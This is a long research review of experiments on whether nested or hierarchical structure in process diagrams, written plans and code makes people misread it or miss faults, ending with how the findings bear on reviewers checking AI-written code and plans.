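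There were only six questions at a distance of 5 and two at a distance of 7, so neither the drop nor the recovery is strong evidence. Figl and Laue say they had too few distant pairs to draw reliable conclusions about deep nesting. The measure is still useful because it separates how deeply steps are nested from how far apart they are. If difficulty depends on distance rather than depth, a reviewer could check two neighbouring steps at the sixth level without much trouble, but struggle to spot a conflict between a step at the sixth level and one at the first.

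The type of question may have mattered too. Students were right at least 80% of the time about order and concurrency, but only about 70% of the time about repetition and whether two activities excluded each other. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

The most worrying mistake involved two activities a short distance apart, on alternative branches of the same block. Students were asked whether both could happen in one run of the process, and 76% said no. Both could, because the block was inside a loop and the process could take a different branch on each pass. Figl and Laue think the students didn't look outside the block because they had already found a convincing answer in the nearby symbols.

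### The same hierarchy, two kinds of question

Zugal and colleagues tested abstraction and fragmentation separately. They drew each of four real processes with and without sub-processes. Nine people with experience of process modelling each saw two flat models and two with sub-processes, and answered eight questions about each model. Abstraction should make half the questions easier, because the reader could ignore the contents of the sub-processes. The other half required the reader to combine information from different sub-processes.

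Participants rated their mental effort after each question, and the researchers divided each rating by that person's average. A score of 1.05 therefore means 5% more effort than usual.

| Type of question | Measure | Flat | With sub-processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader can ignore the boxes' contents | Effort | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| | Correct | 99% | 96% |
| Reader must combine boxes | Effort | 0.95 | 1.02 |
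| | Correct | 96% | 89% |

Sub-processes reduced effort for one kind of question and increased it for the other (p = 0.043 in both cases). If the researchers had pooled the questions, they would have found an average of 1.00 for both layouts and might have concluded that hierarchy has no effect. They suspect this is why earlier experiments disagreed. The experiments on composite states didn't sort their questions this way, so opposite effects may have cancelled out in their averages too.

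Neither difference in accuracy was significant. Still, participants made 11 mistakes with sub-processes and 4 without, and the researchers traced 4 of the 11 to the hierarchy. With nine people, this experiment could have detected only a large effect on accuracy. Even the results for effort are shaky, because the researchers analyzed 36 averages from those nine people as if they were independent.

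In the recordings, some readers of the flat models covered the irrelevant parts with a hand, which is direct evidence that they wanted abstraction. Readers of models with sub-processes pushed aside the sheets they didn't need.

Model size seems to have mattered, as the theory predicts. When participants described what a whole process was for, they needed less effort with sub-processes in the two larger models (1.55 against 1.93) and more in the two smaller ones (1.72 against 1.43). In one of the larger models, everybody eventually described the same three parts, but readers of the flat version took 62% of their time to mention them, compared with 17% for readers of the version with sub-processes. Seeing how a design divides up is a benefit, although the sub-process boxes had already shown readers the three parts.

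### When the answer is in two diagrams

*On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation* (Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 46 people, mostly researchers and students. They studied a process for handling shipping containers, with 41 activities spread over six diagrams, and could see only one diagram at a time. They judged eight statements about pairs of activities as correct or incorrect while a device tracked their eyes. In half the statements, both activities were in the same diagram, and in the other half they were in different diagrams.

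| | Both activities in one diagram | Activities in two diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98% | 74% |
| Time per statement | 54 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Difficulty, from 0 to 4 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

All these differences were significant, and nobody was more accurate on the statements that involved two diagrams. A person who guesses on a true-or-false question will be right half the time, so if people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 74% means they knew it only about 48% of the time.

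Schreiber and colleagues used eye tracking to divide each person's time into search, which lasted until the person had looked at both activities, and inference, which was everything afterwards. With two diagrams, search took 17 seconds longer and inference took 53 seconds longer. Most of the delay therefore came from working out how the activities were related, perhaps because people had to remember one diagram while looking at the other.

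This is the clearest result in the literature on hierarchy, but it doesn't come from a comparison of nested and flat designs. The six diagrams were side by side, not nested, and nobody saw the whole process in a single diagram. Questions about activities in different parts of a process may be harder in any layout. The experiment by Zugal and colleagues does compare layouts, and its results on effort agree, but it is far smaller.

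### From diagrams to plans

A written plan with subtasks resembles a process model with sub-processes. Its headings let a reviewer see the main parts and skip the details, and a tool can hide them completely. Evidence from diagrams suggests that this structure will make some faults easier to catch and others harder.

The plan for moving a company's documents to a new server includes, under "migrate permissions", a step to test the new access rules on ten accounts. If all ten belong to administrators, who can open everything anyway, the test is useless, and a reviewer can discover this without leaving the subtask. But suppose the accounts are fine and a step under "close the old server" deletes the original access rules before the test has finished. Each subtask looks reasonable by itself. The reviewer can find the fault only by comparing the two and checking their order, which is the kind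 of work that people found hard in the experiments.

The loop mistake can also occur in plans. A plan might include the step "empty the transfer folder, then copy the files into it", which is harmless if it happens once. If the step is inside a task that repeats for every department, each round could delete the files from the one before, and a reviewer who looks only at the step will approve it.

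These are reasonable inferences, but no experiment here tested them on plans. The participants also had a big advantage because the question specified which activities to compare, whereas a reviewer has to think of the comparison first. A plan with n subtasks has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so ten subtasks have 45 pairs. If checking each pair took as long as judging a statement about two of Schreiber and colleagues' diagrams, checking them all would take about an hour and a half. Most reviewers will check a few pairs that look risky, and the experiments didn't measure how well they would choose those pairs.

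These experiments also tested whether participants understood a diagram, not whether they could find faults in it. Abstraction might be riskier when looking for faults, because a detail that doesn't matter to a question about the design may be where the design is wrong. A reviewer can't know that a folded subtask is irrelevant without opening it or trusting its heading, and if an AI agent wrote the plan, it also wrote the heading.

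Reviewing a plan also means judging whether the inner steps would achieve the outer task, and none of these experiments tested that. A plan in ordinary prose may not even make the order of its steps clear, whereas a process model has fixed rules for reading it.

Most of these studies compared one level of hierarchy with none, but companies typically use at least three levels of process model, according to research described in *Visualising Process Model Hierarchies* (Figl, Koschmider and Kriglstein, 2013). The only experiment here that compared different depths of folding stopped at two levels, so we can only guess at the effect of a third or fourth level of subtasks.

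## Do readers misread nested code more often, or only read it more slowly?

The number of wrong answers is the first point on which the two explanations clearly disagree. The memory explanation predicts more wrong answers about nested code than about flat code with the same conditions. The rival explanation predicts about the same number for both, though nested code may still take longer to read.

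The difference matters because a reviewer who misreads code usually doesn't know it, whereas slow reading only takes more time. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026), a catalogue of beginners' mistakes, includes a misreading specific to nesting. Some students treat an `if` inside another `if` as though the two came one after the other, so they think the inner block can run even when the outer condition is false. Suppose a script backs up files `if files_changed`, inside `if disk_has_space`. A reviewer who made this mistake would believe that changed files get backed up even when the disk is full. Professionals presumably make this mistake much less often, but they might make others.

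### Three ways to check a number

*Syntax, Predicates, Idioms* (Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson, 2019) is the closest thing to a direct test. In an online game, the researchers showed 220 professional programmers short pieces of JavaScript and asked what each would print, with a countdown of 60 or 90 seconds. They recorded how often people were wrong, and how long they took when they were right.

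Of the 40 pieces of code, 33 did the same job, which was to check whether a number x falls inside any of several ranges. The researchers wrote this check in three main ways. Here they are for four ranges, with `and` and `or` in place of the original symbols (`and` applies before `or`):

```
a   x>0 and x<10  or  x>20 and x<30  or  x>40 and x<50  or  x>60 and x<70

b   x>0 and x<70 and (x<10 or (x>20 and (x<30 or (x>40 and (x<50 or x>60)))))

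c   x>40 and (x<50 or x>60 and x<70)  or  x<30 and (x>20 or x<10 and x>0)
```

Version a is a flat list of the ranges. Version b checks that x is between the lowest and highest bounds, then checks the remaining bounds in order, opening more brackets as it goes. Version c splits the ranges into an upper and a lower half, then splits each half again.

Each version also came as a set of ifs with one comparison apiece. To convert a condition, the researchers turned each `and` into an `if` inside another `if`, and each `or` into an `if` in the `else` branch. For three ranges, their rules turn versions a and b into something like this, where `elif` means "else if":

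```
# version a                    # version b
if x > 40:                     if x > 0:
    if x < 50: print(1)            if x < 50:
    else: print(2)                     if x < 10: print(1)
elif x > 20:                           elif x > 20:
    if x < 30: print(3)                    if x < 30: print(2)
    else: print(4)                         elif x > 40: print(3)
elif x > 0:                                else: print(4)
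    if x < 10: print(5)                else: print(5)
    else: print(6)                 else: print(6)
else: print(7)                 else: print(7)
```

Even the "flat" version has some nesting when written with ifs. Both versions have six comparisons and seven possible outputs, but a `print` is inside at most two ifs in version a and up to four in version b (counting an `elif` as the same level as its `if`). This makes them a fairly good comparison of shallow and deep code.

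### Slower, but not clearly less accurate

In the first analysis, which combined the two forms, people took 17.5 seconds on version a and 21.1 on version b (p = 0.0036), and they were wrong 11.9% of the time on a and 18.6% on b (p = 0.058). On version c they were wrong 25.2% of the time, and c differed from a in both time and errors (p < 0.00001 for each). Because the researchers ran 31 tests on each measure, they also used a stricter threshold of 0.0016, which the differences between a and b don't meet.

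These figures seem to show that nesting makes people both slower and less accurate. They look different when the two forms are separated:

| Share of wrong answers | Version a | Version b | Version c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written as ifs | 17.5% | 19.0% | 25.0% |
| Written as one condition | 8.2% | 18.2% | 25.4% |
| Both forms combined | 11.9% | 18.6% | 25.2% |

With ifs, people took about three seconds longer on version b than on version a (19.9 against 16.6 seconds, p = 0.049), but made errors at almost the same rate (p = 0.961). Version c had more errors than version a, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.175). The strong result for errors comes from the single conditions, where people did unusually well on version a.

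It's tempting to blame the brackets in versions b and c for this. But the researchers also tested a flattened form of version b:

```
x>0 and x<70 and (x<10  or  x>20 and x<30  or  x>40 and x<50  or  x>60)
```

The flattened form has the same comparisons as version b in the same order, but with one pair of brackets instead of five. People got 19.6% wrong with the flattened form and 18.2% wrong with the deep one. If the deep brackets had misled people, removing them should have reduced errors. People were about two seconds faster with the flattened form, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.129).

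A better explanation is that version a keeps the two ends of each range together, as in `x>20 and x<30`, which makes the range easy to see. Version b and its flattened form separate the ends of the first and last ranges. Version c also puts the numbers out of order, which Ajami and colleagues list as a possible source of difficulty. Version c had the most errors, even though with four ranges the conversion rules give it only three levels of ifs, compared with five for version b.

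The extra time on version b may not be due to depth either, because readers probably had more comparisons to work out. The longest route through the ifs passes four comparisons in version a and six in version b, and the researchers say they chose values of x that made people go through the whole expression. That explanation fits Morzeck and colleagues' model, which predicts reading time from how much code a person has to read.

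By contrast, adding conditions by going from two ranges to three raised the share of wrong answers from 14.5% to 20.6% (p = 0.0081) and the time people took by 16.5%.

All this suggests that depth does little harm of its own, but the evidence isn't strong. Version b received only 55 answers in its deep form and 56 in its flattened form. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with deep brackets raising the error rate by up to 13 percentage points or lowering it by up to 16.

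The task was also unlikely to reveal any effect of memory limits on reading the if statements. People only had to trace one number through the code. They didn't have to work out every condition under which a line runs, which should cause the most trouble if the memory explanation is right.

### Many ifs or one long condition

Programmers can replace nested ifs with a single if that combines their conditions. Ajami and colleagues compared the two forms across all three versions. People read the nested ifs slightly faster (19.5 seconds against 21.2, p = 0.045), but gave wrong answers 20.8% of the time, against 14.2% for single conditions.

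The difference in errors can't count as a significant finding, because the researchers used a one-sided test of whether single conditions were harder. The p-value of 0.970 shows only that the data did not support that hypothesis.

The uneven mix of versions also inflates the difference. Version a, whose single condition was very easy, accounted for 56% of the answers about single conditions but only 38% of the answers about ifs. Weighting the three versions equally reduces the difference from 6.6 points to about 3.2.

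Luck may account for some of the remaining difference. A single condition had two possible outputs, "in a range" and "not in a range", so a person who misread it could still give the right answer. The ifs had seven outputs, and a person who followed the wrong branch would give the wrong digit. The researchers recognised that the outputs differed but thought this mattered little in practice.

The Shape of Code blog post *How should involved if-statement conditionals be structured?* reports the opposite result for errors. In its regression models, fitted to the same experiment, people were both faster and more accurate with nested ifs. The post reports 1,583 answers, about three times as many as in the comparison above, so it must include other sizes or forms of the code, which may be why the results differ.

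The post also suggests that nested ifs could be easier than long conditions because a reader who moves on from an `if` to its `else` can forget some of what came before, while a long condition has no point where this is possible. This fits what programmers told the researchers after being observed playing the game. They said nested ifs were much easier, though the measurements don't show nearly so large a difference.

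So a rule against deep nesting could backfire if programmers obey it by writing longer conditions. Early returns, as in the flat access check, avoid this problem because each condition stays short, but the experiment didn't include them.

### People slow down when code looks hard

If people read nested code more slowly but understand it about as well, the extra time may keep them accurate. But this only works if they notice that the code is difficult.

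Two loops in the experiment checked x against three ranges. One calculated the ends of each range with arithmetic, and the other looked them up in a list. People who got both right took about 46 seconds on the arithmetic loop and 33 on the list loop. But people were wrong about the arithmetic loop 32.5% of the time and the list loop 45% of the time. Ajami and colleagues suggest that people took care with the arithmetic because they saw it was demanding, but relaxed with the list because it looked easy. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only a plausible explanation.

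Loops with unusual limits provide better evidence. Programmers normally write a loop to cover a whole list, but some of these skipped the first item, the last item or both. People spent no longer on them than on normal loops (15.0 seconds against 15.5), but were wrong 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for normal loops (p = 0.0003), apparently because they saw what they expected to see.

Across all 40 pieces of code, the correlation between time and errors was only 0.35, so reviewers can't assume they read code correctly just because they read it quickly.

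Deep nesting may prompt people to slow down because the indentation is easy to see, but a loop that stops one item early has no such visual cue. If this is right, some of the code that reviewers are most likely to misread is shallow and looks familiar.

### What 427 pieces of code show

Muñoz Barón and colleagues looked for the same pattern in data from 10 studies, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. They calculated how strongly people's performance correlated with the code's Cognitive Complexity, the score that adds extra points for nesting.

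| | Studies | Pieces of code | Average correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

The score accounts for about 29% of the variation in time (a correlation of 0.54) but less than 2% of the variation in correct answers (−0.13). In at least one study, people did considerably better on the code with higher scores, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such code generally misleads readers.

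Muñoz Barón and colleagues think that people probably found some of the code harder but spent more time on it to make sure they were right. They note that Börstler and Paech had noticed the same thing with longer code. This explanation is reasonable, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it. Testing it would require limiting people's time and measuring whether their accuracy falls faster on nested code than on flat code.

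The correlation may also be weak because accuracy is harder to measure. If ten people answer a question that 80% of programmers would get right, the share of correct answers will often be off by more than ten percentage points by chance. This noise weakens any correlation. Easy code also weakens it, because almost everyone gets it right whatever its score.

The meta-analysis provides even less evidence about depth. The pieces of code differed in length, purpose, language and number of conditions, and a long row of ifs also gets a high score, so the correlation with time could arise without any nesting. To rule this out, an experiment would have to change only the depth.

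The code in these studies was also much simpler than the deeply nested code people worry about. SonarSource's tool flags functions that score above 15, and only two of the studies included any code above that level.

The evidence is also limited for oversight, because participants looked for bugs in only one of the 10 studies. That study had 72 professionals and six pieces of code, and it contributed only timing data. The weak correlation with correct answers therefore comes entirely from other tasks, such as predicting output and filling in missing words.

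### Does counting the nesting help?

If nesting makes code harder to understand, a score that counts it should predict performance better than one that ignores it. Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022) tested this on the same 10 data sets in *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure as a Predictor*. They trained models to predict people's performance from Cognitive Complexity, cyclomatic complexity, length, maximum nesting depth and a few other measures, then checked each model's predictions on code left out of its training.

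No measure was consistently the best. For Ajami and colleagues' data, the average error in predicting time was 27% with Cognitive Complexity, 25% with nesting depth, 23% with length and 21% with cyclomatic complexity, which does not account for nesting. For 50 Java methods that professionals had read, all four measures had errors of between 30% and 32% in predicting correct answers.

This counts against the scoring formula, but it doesn't test depth very well. The average maximum depth was 1.04 and the median was 1, so in at least half the code no control structure was inside another. In a few cases the depth varied so little that the researchers couldn't build a model from it. With so few deeply nested examples, it is hard to show whether deep nesting is harmful.

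In a later experiment with deeper code, *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*, Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023) asked three Master's students to fix faults in 32 methods from real Java projects. The methods had an average maximum depth of 2.8, and the deepest had seven levels. Predictions of fix time were off by an average of 31% when based on nesting depth, 31% with Cognitive Complexity and 27% with cyclomatic complexity. Combining the measures didn't make the predictions more accurate.

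Those predictions are barely better than guessing the average time for every method. The times averaged 28 minutes with a standard deviation of 12, so if they roughly followed a normal curve, someone who always guessed 28 minutes would be off by about a third. A study with only three participants can't settle much, but this one gives no reason to think depth is a particularly good warning sign.

*NRevisit* (2025) also argues that scores based on structure alone don't reflect the difficulties programmers have. It proposes measuring how often a programmer's gaze returns to the same region of code. This measure could help researchers study nesting, since it would show how often readers go back to check an outer condition.

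### When extra time is enough

Slower reading matters because it can indicate that code is harder to understand. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had five professional engineers agree on a ranking of eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand. They then gave the same code to 44 students and compared 14 ways of measuring comprehension. The time students took to answer questions about inputs and outputs matched the experts' ranking best, and measures of time generally matched it better than measures of correctness.

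So slow reading is probably a sign of difficulty. But the experts ranked how hard the code was to understand, not how likely a reviewer was to miss a fault in it. Eight pieces of code are also very few for comparing 14 measures.

Extra time can make up for the difficulty only if people take enough of it and know when to stop. In the experiment with the 32 Java methods, every student eventually fixed every method. Because they had no time limit, knew that each method was faulty, and could run tests to check their fixes, difficult code could only take them longer.

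Reviewers usually have other work to do, and they have no test to show them what they missed. At the average speed in Ajami and colleagues' experiment, a reader would get through about 217 checks in an hour on version a of the ifs, but only about 181 on version b. A reviewer with one hour to do 217 checks on version b would have to skip about 36 or hurry. Jahncke (2023), in *The Influence of Code Complexity on Review Efficiency, Effectiveness and Workload*, found that professional developers took longer to review more complex code and still found fewer of its faults.

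## Does nesting hide faults from someone looking for them?

The developers in Jahncke's study missed more faults in complex code, but complexity covers much more than nesting. Johnson, Lubo and colleagues (2019) came closer to isolating nesting in *An Empirical Study Assessing Source Code Readability in Comprehension*. They had people read short Java methods, some faulty, and say whether each was correct. The detailed results are in Lubo's master's thesis, *Influencia del uso de recomendaciones de legibilidad en la facilidad de comprensión* (Lubo Argumedo, 2019).

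The thesis contradicts itself on its main point. In the English abstract, Lubo Argumedo writes that the results suggest less nesting helps people find bugs, and the Spanish abstract makes the same claim without "suggest". But the discussion chapter reports no effect of nesting on whether people judged the code correctly.

### Four problems, each written four ways

The researchers tested two pieces of common advice: minimise nesting, and avoid do-while loops, which check their condition at the end instead of the beginning. For the advice on nesting they chose four small problems:

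- Return the greatest of three numbers.
- Turn a mark out of 100 into a letter grade.
- Turn a body mass index into a weight category.
- Count how many of three numbers are positive.

They wrote four kinds of method for each problem: correct with little nesting, correct with more nesting, faulty with little nesting, and faulty with more nesting. Each of the 275 participants read one method per problem and saw each kind once. For example, someone might get a faulty nested method for the greatest number, a faulty flat one for the grades, a correct nested one for the weight categories and a correct flat one for the count. The 24 versions of the questionnaire covered every way of matching the four kinds to the four problems.

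Participants read the problem statement before the code, so they knew what the method was supposed to do. They also knew they would have to judge whether it was correct. They had no time limit, but once they pressed "Next" they couldn't see the code again. They then rated its readability, chose one of four statements about its behaviour, rated their confidence, and said whether the method was correct.

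A real reviewer can look back at the code. Taking the code away should have made memory matter more, and so made nesting more likely to hurt performance than in an ordinary review.

### Much easier to read, slightly easier to judge

The thesis reports effects as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations, like Hedges' g. Here is what less nesting did:

| Measure | Effect of less nesting (d) | p |
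|---|---|---|
| Readability rating | 1.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Reading time | −0.48 | < 0.0001 |
| Confidence | 0.45 | < 0.0001 |
| Correct answer about behaviour | 0.12 | 0.0495 |
| Correct verdict on the code | 0.07 | 0.257 |

An effect of 1.10 is large. If the ratings roughly followed a normal curve, a flat method picked at random would get a better rating than a nested one about 78% of the time. The last two effects are much smaller. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points. Less nesting therefore improved answers about behaviour by at most six percentage points and verdicts by at most three and a half.

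Participants also compared two correct methods side by side, and 87% found the less nested one more readable. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the same kind of comparison 67% preferred the method without a do-while loop, even though avoiding those loops had no significant effect on reading time, confidence, answers or verdicts.

More troubling, flattening the code made people considerably surer of their understanding but barely changed how often their verdicts were right. They were also about as confident after reading faulty methods as after reading correct ones (p = 0.18), so their confidence was a poor guide to whether a method had a fault. The Python programmers who judged AI-written assertions had the same problem.

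### Can both accounts of the bugs be right?

The abstract's claim about bugs probably rests on the question about behaviour, which was partly about faults. In the problem of finding the greatest of three numbers, three of the four statements were that the method fails on a particular input, such as 1, 1 and 2. The fourth was that it works when all the numbers are zero. The questions for the other problems were similar. To answer a question about a faulty method, participants usually had to know which input would expose the fault.

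A more mundane possibility is that the sentence in the abstract comes from an analysis the thesis leaves out. Two teams analysed the data separately, and the thesis presents only the second team's analysis, on the grounds that the results were similar.

The p-value of 0.0495 is only just significant, and it comes from one of five tests of less nesting. The usual corrections for running several tests would make it non-significant. However, the tests treated the nested and flat answers as though they came from different people. Comparing each person's nested and flat answers would have removed differences in ability between people and might have strengthened the result.

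The null result for verdicts is no more conclusive. The tests appear to have used answers from about 258 people, judging by the p-values and effect sizes. That sample size would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.19 for the effect on verdicts, so less nesting could have made verdicts up to about 3 percentage points worse or up to about 10 points better.

Guessing may explain much of the difference between the two measures. Suppose a share k of participants know the answer and the rest guess. The behaviour question has four options and the verdict has two, so the expected scores are:

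behaviour = k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75k

verdict = k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.5 + 0.5k

Any gain in k therefore raises the verdict score by only two thirds as much as it raises the behaviour score. If the two scores are about equally spread out, an effect of 0.12 on the behaviour score should mean an effect of about 0.08 on the verdict score, and the thesis reports 0.07. The abstract and the discussion may well describe the same small benefit, which was significant on only one of the two measures.

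The tables are consistent with a small average improvement in people's ability to judge these methods, but they don't establish one, and they make a large one unlikely.

### A better average can hide more missed faults

Participants were much more likely to accept a faulty method than to reject a correct one (d = 0.70, p < 0.0001). The thesis doesn't give percentages, but if 75% of all verdicts were right, an effect of this size would mean that participants accepted about 39% of faulty methods and rejected about 11% of correct ones. The methods were only a few lines long, and participants had read exactly what each one was supposed to do.

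This bias makes the effect of nesting on verdicts hard to interpret, because the effect combines correct and faulty methods and could partly reflect a change in people's criterion. Here are two invented sets of results:

| | Correct code approved | Faults caught | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, nested | 89% | 58% | 73.5% |
| First set, flat | 90% | 63% | 76.5% |
| Second set, nested | 85% | 62% | 73.5% |
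| Second set, flat | 94% | 59% | 76.5% |

Both sets fit the published effects, which are about 0.07 for less nesting and 0.70 for correctness. People catch more faults in flat code in the first set, but fewer in the second. The average still improves in the second set, only because people raise fewer false alarms.

The second set is plausible. People found the flat methods much more readable and felt more confident after reading them, and either could make someone quicker to approve.

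The researchers could use their existing data to check which is closer to the truth, because every participant judged one faulty nested method and one faulty flat one. With 258 participants, they would probably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in the share of faults caught, but they wouldn't detect a difference of 3 points.

### More than the nesting changed

The less nested methods were also six lines shorter on average, and Lubo Argumedo thinks this probably explains why people read them faster. Argumedo points out that the methods in the do-while part of the experiment were about 17% longer and also took longer to read. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, found that the number of lines in a method correlates strongly with the comprehension measures used in earlier studies and may have distorted their results.

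Flattening can change the method of solution as well. The thesis illustrates the advice on nesting with two ways of finding the greatest of three numbers, which look like this in Python:

```
# less nested                     # more nested
largest = a                       if a < b:
if b > largest: largest = b           if b < c: largest = c
if c > largest: largest = c           else:     largest = b
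                                  else:
                                      if a < c: largest = c
                                      else:     largest = a
```

The first version keeps a running maximum and has two conditions, while the second works through the possible orderings and has three. The difference would be bigger for counting positive numbers, which takes three ifs in a row but seven in a fully nested version that covers every combination. Under the rival explanation, people should do better with the shorter versions of these programs even if nesting is harmless.

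The first version also repeats a pattern, so a reader who understands its second line has nearly understood its third. In *How Programmers Read Regular Code*, Jbara and Feitelson describe earlier evidence that repetitive code can be as easy to understand as an irregular function that does the same job, despite being longer and having more control structures. So six extra lines don't always make code harder to understand, and some of the benefit in the nesting experiment may have come from repetition.

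The nested and flat access checks are a fairer comparison because they have the same four conditions in the same order, although the flat version is still longer.

About 62% of the participants had never worked as professional programmers, and only 22% were doing so at the time. Roughly 47% took part without supervision, so some may have used tools or taken breaks despite the instructions. The materials were in English, the first language of only about a quarter of the participants. Among people who rated their English reading as very good, less nesting had an effect of 1.33 on readability ratings and 0.69 on confidence. Among those who rated it as poor, the effects were 0.86 and 0.07. Perhaps people who struggled with the problem statement were unsure of themselves regardless of how the code was nested.

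The researchers also had no systematic way of choosing the faults, a weakness that matters more for oversight. Lubo Argumedo accepts that other kinds of fault might have given different results.

### Reviews with planted defects

Experiments on code review come closer to a reviewer's job, but they tend to vary things other than nesting. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes several. In one, 183 students did 915 reviews with or without a tool that turned reviewing into a game, and the game had no effect on review quality. Another varied whether reviewers had a tool that analyses the impact of a change.

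*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) is more relevant to nesting because it is about presentation. The experiment compared changes that mixed several purposes with smaller, self-contained ones. Separating the purposes made no detectable difference to the number of defects reviewers found or the time they took, although it should have made their job easier. The researchers suggest that the extra load of mixed changes might do harm only when someone has to review many changes every day.

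The same could be true of nesting. Participants in the 2019 experiment read eight methods in about 20 minutes, which is less than someone who approves other people's code usually reads in a morning.

In *First Come First Served*, the experiment on file order, the researchers planted two defects without telling participants. In the nesting experiment, participants knew they would have to give a verdict, and half the methods were faulty. Reviewers who expect most code to be fine may search less carefully, but participants in the nesting experiment had little reason to expect that.

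Eye tracking could help explain how a reader misses a fault, since it shows whether they looked at the relevant condition. Horikawa, Uwano and Yoshioka (2026), in *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements*, found that people who answered correctly moved their gaze between parts of a program differently from those who answered incorrectly. Park, Johnson and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the nesting experiment, also used eye tracking in *An eye tracking study assessing source code readability rules for program comprehension*. Both papers are about comprehension, and reviewers may look at code differently when they are searching for faults.

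### Faults on one line and faults between levels

Whether nesting hides a fault probably depends on the kind of fault. Suppose the programmer of the access check writes `user.team != doc.team` where the nested version needs `==`, so the function lets in only people from other teams. A reviewer who knows the company's rule can see the mistake on that line, however deeply the line is nested.

Now suppose the function should say "wrong team" to people from other teams and "not available" to anyone else it refuses. Here are two versions, without the check for inactive accounts:

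```
# as intended                      # else one level too deep
if user.signed_in:                 if user.signed_in:
    if user.team == doc.team:          if user.team == doc.team:
        if not doc.locked:                 if not doc.locked:
            return "open"                      return "open"
    else:                                  else:
        return "wrong team"                    return "wrong team"
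return "not available"             return "not available"
```

The two versions contain the same words in the same order. In the faulty one, a team member who tries to open a locked document gets the message "wrong team", while someone on the wrong team gets "not available". No single line is wrong, so to find the fault, a reviewer has to see which `if` the `else` belongs to, recall what that `if` tests, and notice that the message doesn't fit.

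Indentation makes the first step easy in Python, as long as both lines are on the screen. In Java, indentation has no effect on what the program does. Without braces, an `else` belongs to the nearest `if` that can take it, even if the programmer lined it up with a different `if`. A reviewer who trusts the layout would approve the faulty version because it looks identical to the correct one.

If the memory explanation is right, deep nesting should hide the misplaced `else` much more than the wrong operator. The distance between the lines should also matter, as it seemed to for related steps in Figl and Laue's process models.

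Flat code rules out this particular fault, because each message comes directly under its own condition. But it allows others. Say the company lets administrators open documents that belong to other teams, and a programmer adds that exception at the top of the flat access check:

```
if user.is_admin:
    return True
if not user.signed_in:
    return False
if not user.active:
    return False
```

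An administrator whose account the company has closed can now open any document, locked or not. Again, each line looks reasonable, but the lines are in the wrong order. Flattening the code has replaced a possible mistake about nesting levels with a possible mistake about order, and it isn't obvious that reviewers would find the second kind more easily.

Beginners misread sequences too. Besides treating nested ifs as consecutive, some students treat consecutive ifs as nested, according to *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops*. They think the second block runs only if both conditions are true. Someone who read the flat access check this way would think it turns away inactive users only if they also haven't signed in.

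Separate ifs may even make some faults easier to spot. The condition `user.team == doc.team and user.signed_in` looks up a person's team before checking that they have signed in, which could crash the program. A reviewer can spot this only if they know that the computer checks the left side first. *Anti-patterns in Students' Conditional Statements* (2024) describes a study by Wiese and colleagues in which 35% of intermediate students understood this about joined conditions. When the researchers split the condition into separate ifs, 54% recognised that the first would run before the second and that the second might never run. Joining conditions to reduce nesting could therefore hide faults of this kind, at least from students.

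Most of the faults in the 2019 experiment may have been confined to a single line. The statements about grades and weight categories include boundary values such as 80 and 18.5, where a `>` in place of `>=` would give the wrong answer. Lubo Argumedo's examples of logical errors are a wrong operator, an index out of bounds and a wrong Boolean expression, all of which can occur on one line.

If so, the small average effect is weak evidence about faults between levels. Suppose only one of the four problems had such a fault, and nesting cut the share of people who caught it by 20 percentage points but did not affect detection in the other three. The share of all faults caught would fall by 5 points. Since half the methods were correct, the share of right verdicts would fall by 2.5 points, an effect of about 0.06.

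## Do the findings carry over to people checking AI-written code and plans?

Nearly all of these experiments used code and diagrams made by people. The results could differ for AI-written code even if people read its `if` statements the same way. AI systems might nest their code less than people do. Reviewers might check AI-written code more carefully because they know where it came from, or there might be so much of it that they hardly check it.

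### How deeply AI systems nest their code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made the largest comparison. They collected 787,562 human-written functions, gave AI models the description and first line of each one, and had the models write the rest. These are the average nesting depths and lengths:

| Language | Deepest level, human | Deepest level, AI | Lines, human | Lines, AI |
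|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1.25 | 0.86 | 12.8 | 6.6 |
| Java | 1.08 | 0.75 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| C | 1.13 | 0.85 | 26.4 | 11.4 |

The AI functions were shallower in every language, but they were also only about half as long. Improta and colleagues think the models left out things that human programmers had included, such as error handling and input checks, which often need an `if`. An access check that ignores locked documents has three levels instead of four, but a reviewer wouldn't want that simplification. The models (gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-oss-20B, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder) were also much weaker than the best ones available when the paper came out.

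Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took length into account in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched public projects for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and extracted the code that the comments referred to. They then matched each piece with older human code from the same project, in the same language and, where possible, within 20% of its length. The nesting depth of the 36,855 functions and similar pieces of AI code did not differ significantly from that of the human code.

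With a sample that large, even a small difference would probably have been statistically significant. The main weakness is that programmers may have edited the AI's code before saving it, and someone supervising an agent can't assume the code has already been edited. Some of the functions were also mislabelled, including 13 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand.

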